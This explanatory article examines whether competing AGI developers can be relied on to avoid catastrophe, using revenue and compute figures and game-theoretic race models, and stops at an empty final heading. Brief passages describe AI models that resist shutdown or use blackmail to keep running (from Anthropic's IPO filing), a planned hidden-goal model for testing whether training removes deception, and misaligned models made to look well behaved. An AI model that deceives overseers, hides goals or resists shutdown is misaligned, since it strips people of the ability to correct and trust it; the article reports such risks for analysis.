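# Competition between companies to build AGI, and whether any one developer can be relied on to avoid catastrophe

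## The companies, what they are building and what is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A few large companies are competing to build it, and several of the people who run them have said that it could kill everyone. Some observers expect company leaders to be careful because their own lives are at stake. Others reply that competition pushes each company to take risks it would not take if it had no rivals.

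There is no agreed test for AGI, and people disagree about how close the best current models are to it. Some companies already name superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, as a further goal.

### The developers and how close they are

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026, five American companies do so. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and the merged company's AI business is now called SpaceXAI. Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) reports that the deal was worth $1.25 trillion. Meta, which owns Facebook, makes the Muse models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to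 build "personal superintelligence for billions of people", according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. They publish the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of many of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them.

These companies' models are close in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines test results into a single capability score, and on that measure OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead lasted a little over three months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on November 18, 2025, and lost it on December 11. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went ahead in June 2026, Epoch AI scored it at 162.5, against 161.7 for the best OpenAI model. That gap is well within the margin of error and equals about three weeks of progress, since the top score has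 been rising by about 14 points a year.

Rankings go out of date quickly. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of its index, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and then Google. Ten months earlier, Google's model had topped a different index, run by Epoch.

It is less clear how far behind the Chinese companies are. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 their models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, and never by less than four. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top American and Chinese models almost closed during 2025. By either estimate, a company that stopped improving its models for a year would probably fall behind several others, at least one of them Chinese.

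### What each stands to gain

AGI could do most office work, so its potential market is a large share of the world's wages. Current AI revenue is small by comparison but growing very fast. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion by August 2026.

Annualized revenue is a loose measure because it scales recent sales, often a single month's, up to a year. Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's figure at $70 billion, while documents the company shared with its backers put it near $50 billion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), the larger number reportedly included gross revenue from partnerships to make comparison with Anthropic easier. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to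 $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports that Anthropic's actual revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier.

Computing power limits how fast a developer can train new models and how many customers it can serve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five American developers was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

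| Developer | Estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it, largely from companies that have AI ambitions of their own. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Part of that money pays for the data centers that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

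Musk's SpaceX both competes with Anthropic and earns money from Anthropic's growth. Its AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly by renting out computing capacity, and its customers include Anthropic and Google (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). Anthropic alone has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029 (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). If Anthropic slowed down and needed fewer chips, SpaceX could lose one of its best customers.

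Google and Meta would survive the failure of their AI models because they have large advertising businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have more at stake because they sell little besides AI models. The six leading Chinese companies are competing with about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

OpenAI's autumn gives some idea of how a weak product affects a developer's finances. Customers were unenthusiastic about its GPT-6.2 model. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. According to the same article, OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, but it held more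 than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. A pause of some months would hurt OpenAI and alarm its investors, but it would be unlikely to bankrupt the company.

### Misalignment, and who bears the cost

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It can happen because developers train a model rather than writing its goals in code. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, which strengthens whatever tendencies produce good scores. A model that shares its developers' aims may score the same as one that has only learned to please its graders.

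Researchers at Anthropic were already working on this in 2023. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a plan by one of them, Evan Hubinger, to build a version of Claude with a hidden aim of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. His colleague Jared Kaplan thought it might, but neither of them knew. The episode illustrates that a company worried about safety might still build advanced models because its researchers think they need such models to study what goes wrong with them.

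When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who says companies commonly list a wide range of risks in these documents. The warning is decent evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but because lawyers have good reason to include every risk, it is poor evidence of how likely the company thinks such outcomes are.

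Catastrophe here means an outcome that kills or permanently disempowers most of humanity, including the developers. They are included because a system with almost any goal will achieve more of it if nobody switches the system off, and the people best placed to switch it off work for the company that made it. An AI capable of overpowering humanity would have no reason to spare them. AI developers could not escape the harm by living elsewhere, as the owner of a factory that poisons a river can.

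Even so, the developer bears only a small fraction of the total harm, and economists call the harm that falls on others an externality. Suppose that a faster schedule adds one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The company's leaders weigh the risk to their own lives, their families and their firm against the profit from going faster. Some eight billion other people run the same added risk, but they count in the decision only as far as the leaders care about them.

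A careless company's mistake can destroy even a careful rival. Anthropic told investors in its filing that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage its business even if its own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Societies usually use lawsuits and insurance premiums to make companies pay for the harm they cause others. Neither works well for catastrophic AI risk. After the worst outcomes, there would be no courts left to hear a lawsuit. CBS News notes that Anthropic conceded the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

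### Two kinds of race

Racing means developing AGI as fast as possible because rivals are doing so. Whether a wish to survive can stop it depends on the companies' situation, which two standard models from game theory might describe. Both models use the idea of an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

Two companies, A and B, can each hold back or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and at first they leave out catastrophe. If both companies hold back, each gets 30. If only one races, it gets 40 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets only 10 because the race is expensive.

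| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (40 rather than 30) or races (10 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer that neither did. Promises do not help, because A gains by racing even if it believes B's promise to hold back.

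Suppose each company also counts a catastrophe as a loss of 200, and the chance of one is zero if both hold back, one in ten if one company races, and one in eight if both do. Each company's expected loss is then 20 if one races and 25 if both do, whichever company causes the catastrophe.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 30, 30 | −20, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, −20 | −15, −15 |

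If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too (30 against 20). If B races, A still prefers to race (−15 against −20), because B's racing already creates most of the danger and A may as well compete for the prize. The game has two equilibria, in which both companies hold back or both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to leave and hunt a hare alone. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is more than one in three.

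The wish to survive made restraint possible for companies that trust each other, but it did not end the race by itself. Its effect depends on how much risk racing adds. In the first table, racing gains a company 10 points whatever its rival does, and the possible loss of 200 outweighs that gain if racing adds more than five percentage points of risk. In the example, a lone racer adds ten percentage points, which is enough to deter it, but a company that joins a race already under way adds only two and a half, which is not. If joining also added more than five, each company would hold back whatever the other did, and self-preservation alone would prevent the race. If even a lone racer added less than five, or believed that it did, the companies would be back in the prisoner's dilemma, even though their wish to survive was just as strong.

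Companies in a stag hunt need good reason to expect restraint from one another, which inspections might provide. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need a limit that binds every developer at once, with penalties large enough to change the payoffs. Trust also becomes harder as the number of companies grows. If a company gives each of five rivals an 80% chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only about one in three.

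It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* recounts that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed in September 2026 that the race should slow, while their companies went on launching products. Companies in a stag hunt would talk like that, since each would prefer to slow down if the others did, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma might too, because each gains if the others slow down and loses nothing by agreeing.

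### The two claims

The view that developers can be relied on to avoid catastrophe combines two claims, that they want humanity to survive and that this wish is enough to make them act safely under pressure from rivals. People who argue over whether a particular chief executive is sincere are debating the first claim. The second can still be false even if he is entirely sincere.

Evidence on motives comes mainly from what founders and staff have given up for safety and from what they have said, especially in private or before they had a product to sell. Public statements deserve less weight because a company gains customers and political goodwill by seeming careful.

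More kinds of evidence bear on the claim about conduct, and each has its own weakness. Researchers can use formal models to work out when a wish to survive is enough, but not whether those conditions hold. In experiments, real people choose between speed and shared disaster, but only for small sums of money. Evidence about the companies themselves comes from comparing their safety promises with what they did once keeping a promise meant giving something up, and from outsiders who have examined their behavior. Older industries whose operators were exposed to their own accidents offer a longer record, but from a different setting. The attempt in autumn 2026 to slow down together is the most direct test so far, but it is only a few months old.

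## The argument that every developer wants to survive, and the main replies

Some people think competition between AI companies is less dangerous than it looks, because a catastrophe would harm everyone, including the developers. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, argued this in a May 2025 comment on Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025). Sharpe had described a coordination problem in which everyone might privately want to slow down, but nobody wants to be the one urging caution while others race ahead. Barnett replied that founders and employees live in the "blast radius" of their own systems, and that a catastrophe would wipe out billions of dollars in company shares. He thinks each company weighs growth against risk, much as a single careful planner would, and that companies choose different speeds because they disagree about how large the risk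 is.

In its fullest form the argument has six premises:

1. A catastrophe would kill or disempower the people who run AI companies, along with their families, and a dead company earns nothing.
2. These people want to live as much as anyone else does.
3. They know that their work could cause a catastrophe.
4. Customers, insurers and courts punish unsafe products, so even a company that cares only about profit has reason to be careful.
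5. The benefits of AGI, such as higher incomes and new medicines, will reach everyone whichever company builds it, so losing the race is not a disaster.
6. A developer that slows down makes a catastrophe less likely.

If all this is true, each developer should voluntarily avoid going so fast that it adds a serious risk of catastrophe.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The best-known evidence for premise 3 dates from May 30, 2023, when the chief executives of three rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. Signing required little of the executives,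 and the statement contains no estimate of the risk. Sharpe quotes an estimate Amodei gave that October, of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization.

Other people in the industry think catastrophe is very unlikely, and so see little need for restraint. If they are right, developers can be relied on because there is hardly any danger to avoid, but if they are wrong, their wish to survive won't protect anyone, because people only avoid dangers they believe in. Barnett's explanation fits these doubters well. It fits Amodei less well, because someone who accepts a risk above 10% must either value the benefits very highly or have some other reason to continue.

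### When a self-interested developer speeds up

A simple calculation shows how far self-interest can restrain a developer. Suppose a chief executive who cares only about their own life, family and firm is deciding whether to speed up. They value winning the race safely at 100, a rival winning it safely at 0, and a catastrophe at −2,000. Speeding up adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning safely and 2 points to the chance of catastrophe.

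The better chance of winning adds 10 in expected value (10% of 100), while the extra risk subtracts 40 (2% of 2,000). The chief executive therefore holds back out of self-interest alone, as Barnett would expect.

More generally, let *a* be the added chance of winning and *b* the added chance of catastrophe. Let *G* be how much better it is to win than to lose to a rival, and *C* how much worse a catastrophe is than losing. A self-interested developer speeds up when

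*a* × *G* > *b* × *C*

Most replies to the argument change one of these four quantities, but the simplest keeps all four and challenges the conclusion. With the numbers above, the chief executive will accept any added risk below half a percentage point, because 0.5% of 2,000 is 10. For eight billion people, an added risk of half a percentage point means 40 million expected deaths. By premise 5, the public gains little from having one company win instead of another, although it might get the benefits sooner. A risk therefore has to be much larger to count as serious for the developer than for everybody else.

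Katja Grace gives a similar case in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet, which they think has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity. They care a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. A 1% risk to that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, and calling off the project would set their career back by more than that.

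In principle, very little altruism would close the gap. A person who gave each stranger a millionth of the weight they give themselves would count the death of eight billion people as eight thousand times as bad as their own. But concern for others rarely adds up in this way, and AI Impacts points out that people seldom give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it.

Wanting to live can even be a reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might cure disease and aging. Suppose a chief executive expects to live another 40 years, or another 400 if AGI goes well. Even with an 80% chance of catastrophe, building it doubles the executive's remaining life expectancy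 from 40 years to 80. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the related conclusion that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would make sense for humanity as a whole.

This is a strong objection to the step from premise 2 to caution, but it works better against never building AGI than against a short delay. A healthy 50-year-old has well under a 1% chance of dying in the next year. If a year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, even a completely selfish person should wait. So a lone developer that expected safety work to succeed would have good reason to pause for a year or two before the most dangerous steps.

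### "It will be built anyway"

Unlike that lone developer, real developers can't be sure that nobody else will build AGI in the meantime, and many of them doubt premise 6, that slowing down makes catastrophe less likely. Garrison Lovely's *Human level AI is not inevitable*, in Obsolete, describes their reasoning that AGI is too useful for the world not to build it, and that if the present companies don't, someone less responsible will. Grace's *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, includes a version of this among the common objections to slowing down, that criticism will mostly discourage the careful companies and the reckless ones will build AGI first.

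The belief changes *b*. Suppose the same chief executive thinks that rivals will not stop, and that the rivals' work would create nine-tenths of the danger from speeding up anyway. The added risk falls from 2 percentage points to 0.2, and the expected loss is now only 4, against a gain of 10. The chief executive speeds up, although they fear death as much as before. With these numbers, they will speed up if they believe that more than three-quarters of the danger would come anyway.

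A developer's own contribution to the risk can look small. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, gives an example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. Whoever builds one first decides the world's fate. With two such developers, the chance of doom is 86.4%. With three, it is 89.28%, so the third adds less than three points. Each of the three can truthfully claim this about itself, so their separate contributions, counted this way, add up to less than nine points of an 89-point risk.

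The post argues that nobody should excuse a developer on these grounds. A laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance of a pandemic every month is no less to blame because a second laboratory is equally careless. If ten companies each add 1% a month and call it small, together they add about 10% a month. This is a good argument that developers should not consider only their own contribution to the risk, but it is not evidence that they avoid doing so.

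The belief that rivals would carry on if one company quit is reasonable, because the leading companies are so close in capability. But it fails as an argument against a rule that binds every developer at once, because under an effective rule the rivals would stop too. The belief can also be self-fulfilling. Each company sees how fast the others are moving, concludes that they will never slow down, and keeps going, which gives the others more reason to think the same.

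Sharpe cites biological weapons and human cloning as evidence that people can decline to develop a dangerous technology. He concedes that the potential profits from AGI are far larger, and that compliance with limits on it would be harder to check. His examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weak evidence that it is likely with AGI.

A developer that considers itself safer than its rivals can go further and treat its own speed as a safety measure. This makes *b* negative in the sum, which removes the case for holding back. Some developer may well be right about this, but every developer can believe it, and they cannot all be safer than their rivals.

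### When losing looks as bad as catastrophe

Under premise 5, coming second is fairly comfortable. Barnett argues that the main gains from AGI will spread widely, so if a rival cures cancer, everyone's family benefits. An investor or executive may still hate to lose if their company sells little besides AI and might not survive falling behind. A leader may also hate to lose if they distrust the rival and fear what it would do with so much power, as some of OpenAI's founders felt about Google.

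The original sum, in which nobody assumes that the danger will come anyway, strongly favors speeding up if the chief executive considers a rival's victory half as bad as a catastrophe. Losing is then worth −1,000 instead of 0. Winning is 1,100 better than losing, so an extra 10% chance of winning adds 110. A catastrophe is 1,000 worse than losing, so an extra 2% risk of one subtracts only 20.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company could win the race with a system it considers worse than building nothing, if it thinks its rival's system would have been worse still. Such a company would want to survive as much as any other, but would no longer see a world without dangerous AI as one of its options.

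This reply depends heavily on who is in charge. An executive who mainly wants market share would probably find a rival's success annoying but tolerable. Probably few people would sincerely rate a competitor's safe AGI as half as bad as human extinction, but a less extreme rating is enough to make speeding up worthwhile. With the original values, rating a rival's victory at −300 is enough, because the two sides of the sum become 40 and 34.

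### What customers, insurers and courts punish

Premise 4 would hold even if executives cared only about money. Askell and colleagues explain the usual mechanism. Buyers who can tell safe products from dangerous ones pay less for the dangerous ones or avoid them. An accident damages the maker's reputation, brings lawsuits, and may lead to tighter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for many years should consider these costs before it releases anything.

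Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure together keep the minimum level of safety acceptable to most people. The drug industry therefore supports the case for rules more than the case for relying on companies' own sense of danger.

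This mechanism works poorly for AI. Most customers cannot judge how safe a model is, and the company that built it may not know either. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues compare this harm to outsiders with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault that could have harmed pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside the cars.

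Even a perfect court can take no more than a company has. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $20 trillion of damage, it loses $1 trillion, the same as if it had caused only $1 trillion of damage. Askell and colleagues therefore expect companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Insurers may demand safeguards before they agree to cover a company, which could help with moderate accidents but probably not with a catastrophe.

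A deeper problem is that customers react only to failures they can see. A company whose model deletes a user's files will lose sales and work hard to fix the problem, but it loses no sales today over a model that would resist shutdown if it were more capable. Some of the work on visible failures probably reduces the hidden danger too, because a company that gets its models to follow instructions reliably learns something useful about controlling them. But the company may also learn to make a misaligned model look well behaved, and customers would pay just as much for that model.

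Askell and colleagues add that sudden progress would weaken these incentives further. A company whose system put it years ahead of everyone else could gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts had time to react. Their analysis assumes that companies want only profit. They do not find this plausible but use it as a worst case, because they expect other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, to nearly always favor caution.

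### The most optimistic and the most careless

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, they might still disagree about how dangerous the next step is, and the one with the lowest estimate of the danger would take it first. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and gave a simple model of it.

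In the model, *N* people can each take some action that affects everyone. Each estimates its value with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has a chance *p* of mistaking it for beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If an action's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone will mistakenly take the action about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50%, and with five it is about 58%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased toward optimism. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few rabbits would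 do little harm. Many others could have done the same, but one person was enough.

The curse is an objection to premise 3, because it is not enough for most developers to understand the danger. The curse also applies to agreements. If a pause requires everyone's consent, a single company that thinks the pause is unnecessary can block it.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, qualifies this argument. A thoughtful person would realize that their choice matters only if everyone else has declined to act, which suggests the others saw something that person missed. In the post's example, 15 people must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each person's private impression is right 75% of the time. A rational member who thinks publication would be good should publish only about 15% of the time.

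This correction probably helps less in a race. A developer that sees four rivals continuing has no reason to think that it alone is optimistic. It may even conclude from their decisions that the work is safe, when some of them are continuing only because the others are. Developers also profit from going ahead, unlike the altruists in the model. On the other hand, their errors are not independent, since they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. This makes it less likely that only one company will be badly wrong, but more likely that they all will be.

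*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds something similar in a formal model of self-interested competitors, where the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can be an equilibrium.

Carelessness can also help a developer win. Scott Alexander made this argument in *Should AI Be Open?*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in December 2015, just after OpenAI announced its founding. In his example, Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and tests his system until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and wants only to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, making the race unfair. He objected to OpenAI's plan to publish its work because anyone could then use Dr. Good's discoveries and skip the testing, which would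 let the most careless person in the world set the pace.

Premises 1 and 2 are true of Dr. Amoral, since he would die too and presumably wants to live. But he doesn't believe he is in danger, and the race selects for people who don't believe it. The contrast is too sharp in one respect, since safety work can also make a product more reliable and so help a company compete. Anthropic has studied misalignment for years and is still among the leaders. But nobody can tell from its position alone whether caution did little to hold it back or whether it gave up caution to stay there.

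### Whether racing serves the racers

All these replies treat a company's choice to race as sensible, given what its leaders believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't sensible for any actor, including the likely winner, though they write mainly about states. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs in three steps. Each row of the table gives the payoffs to one of two identical competitors, and only their ranking matters.

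| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision lowers the payoff when both developers race. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Many safety tests also become nearly useless, because discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if the company cannot stop without falling behind. Even if misalignment were solved, people could still misuse an AI that obeys them.

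The second revision concerns what the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would let anyone dominate the rest, since rivals can copy or steal what the leader has built. Their argument is more convincing for states than for companies. A company can profit from a small lead without dominating its rivals, because customers may switch to whichever model is currently best.

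The last revision adds the benefits of working together on safety and of checking that others keep to an agreement. Restraint by both sides is now the best outcome for each, which makes the game a stag hunt. If this is right, a developer that understands its own interests should want an agreement and keep to it as long as the others do.

Even in the last row, a competitor whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. They consider that certainty unrealistic, partly because a developer that holds back makes its rivals less likely to race. They also wrote that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing low government investment, open-weight models and the movement of staff between laboratories. In late 2026 that is hard to accept about the companies, though it may be true of governments.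 A chief executive convinced that the others will never stop could agree with nearly everything in the paper and keep racing.

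## Models of a single choice between speed and safety

In the tables in the last two sections, each company could only race or hold back. Real developers also choose how much care to take, and they may be slightly or far ahead of a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduces the model of this choice that most later work starts from. In the model, the risk of disaster can be very high even though no team prefers disaster to a rival's success.

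### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a capability, a number that measures how fast it could build AI without any precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

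A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

A strong wish to survive means low enmity on this scale. The chief executive in the last section valued winning at 100, losing at 0 and catastrophe at −2,000. Losing is therefore 100 points worse than winning, and catastrophe is 2,100 points worse, which gives an enmity of 100/2,100, or about 0.05.

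### How safe the leader can afford to be

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. That level is also its chance of a safe victory, and so its expected payoff. If it stays behind instead, the leader wins safely with probability *s*, and the follower's expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore stays behind if

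(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model.

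With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Lowering enmity to 0.25 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. The follower is then indifferent between overtaking and staying behind, because overtaking with a safety level of 0.6 has an expected payoff of 0.6, and staying behind has one of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

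Both teams would gain from a rule requiring them to adopt complete safety. The leader would still win, since it would remain 0.2 ahead. In the example with an enmity of 0.25, its expected payoff would rise from 0.8 to 1, and the follower's from 0.6 to 0.75. Without such a rule, a leader that adopted complete safety would be overtaken.

Low enmity doesn't help much if the teams are nearly level. With an enmity of 0.05 and a lead of 0.01, the leader's safety is again only 0.2. With no lead, it is zero, however little the teams mind losing. Taken literally, the model implies that two evenly matched developers would take no precautions, even if both were terrified of extinction.

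### How much a small lead matters

That extreme result depends on an assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, which means that level teams can always gain by cutting safety a tiny bit further. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. In their version, a team whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *k*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 6, an advantage of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

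For two level teams, the result is easy to work out. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the cut, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when *m* × *e* × *s*/4 = 1/2, so each team chooses

*s* = 2/(*m* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

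At *m* = 6, evenly matched teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of one-third, and those with an enmity of 0.25 choose complete safety. Two chief executives with an enmity of 0.05 would take every precaution unless *m* were above 40. When *m* is 40, a company with an advantage of 0.1 wins 98% of the time. So self-preservation can make evenly matched companies careful, provided that a small lead doesn't decide who wins.

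Polborn finds that decisiveness matters just as much when any developer's product, not only the winner's, could cause the disaster. If a technological edge is decisive enough, all the players drop all their limits, even if they value victory at almost nothing compared with avoiding catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that because a catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, it cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, and they race however terrible it would be. The catastrophe cancels out only if the danger is the same whoever deploys first, which is not the case if one developer's extra care would make disaster less likely.

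So far, small leads in AI have not been very decisive, since the companies that lost first place stayed in business. A small lead would be much more decisive if the first company to build AGI could use it to pull away from everyone else. Companies might therefore be fairly careful for years and then abandon caution as AGI gets close, when it matters most.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. A high μ means that talent and resources matter more than cutting corners. They compare three cases: no team knows any capabilities, even its own; each team knows only its own; and each team knows everyone's. In the first case, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*e* × *n*), up to 1. The table applies their formulas with μ set at 2.

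| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster in every row. When capabilities are public, the risk rises because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. The risk can fall when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, it falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Other models give different results for the number of competitors, and in Polborn's, two can even be the most dangerous number.

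More surprisingly, information about capability can increase the danger. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to take the risk. When teams can see that they are close, the follower knows that a modest cut in safety would put it in front, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. Seeing a wide gap has the opposite effect, because the follower gives up and the leader has less need to cut safety. At the values in the table, the extra danger from close races outweighs the benefit of wide gaps.

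This result holds only under some conditions, though. Armstrong and colleagues note that when enmity and μ are both low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing everyone's capability is riskier only in decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, which of the two cases is riskier changes at *m* = 6.

AI companies are somewhere between these cases, since they publish test results for released models but keep unreleased ones private. The finding is a reason to worry about public rankings that show how close the companies are to each other. It isn't an argument against inspecting safety precautions, because the teams in these models choose at the same time and never find out how careful a rival has been.

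### If nobody has to build it

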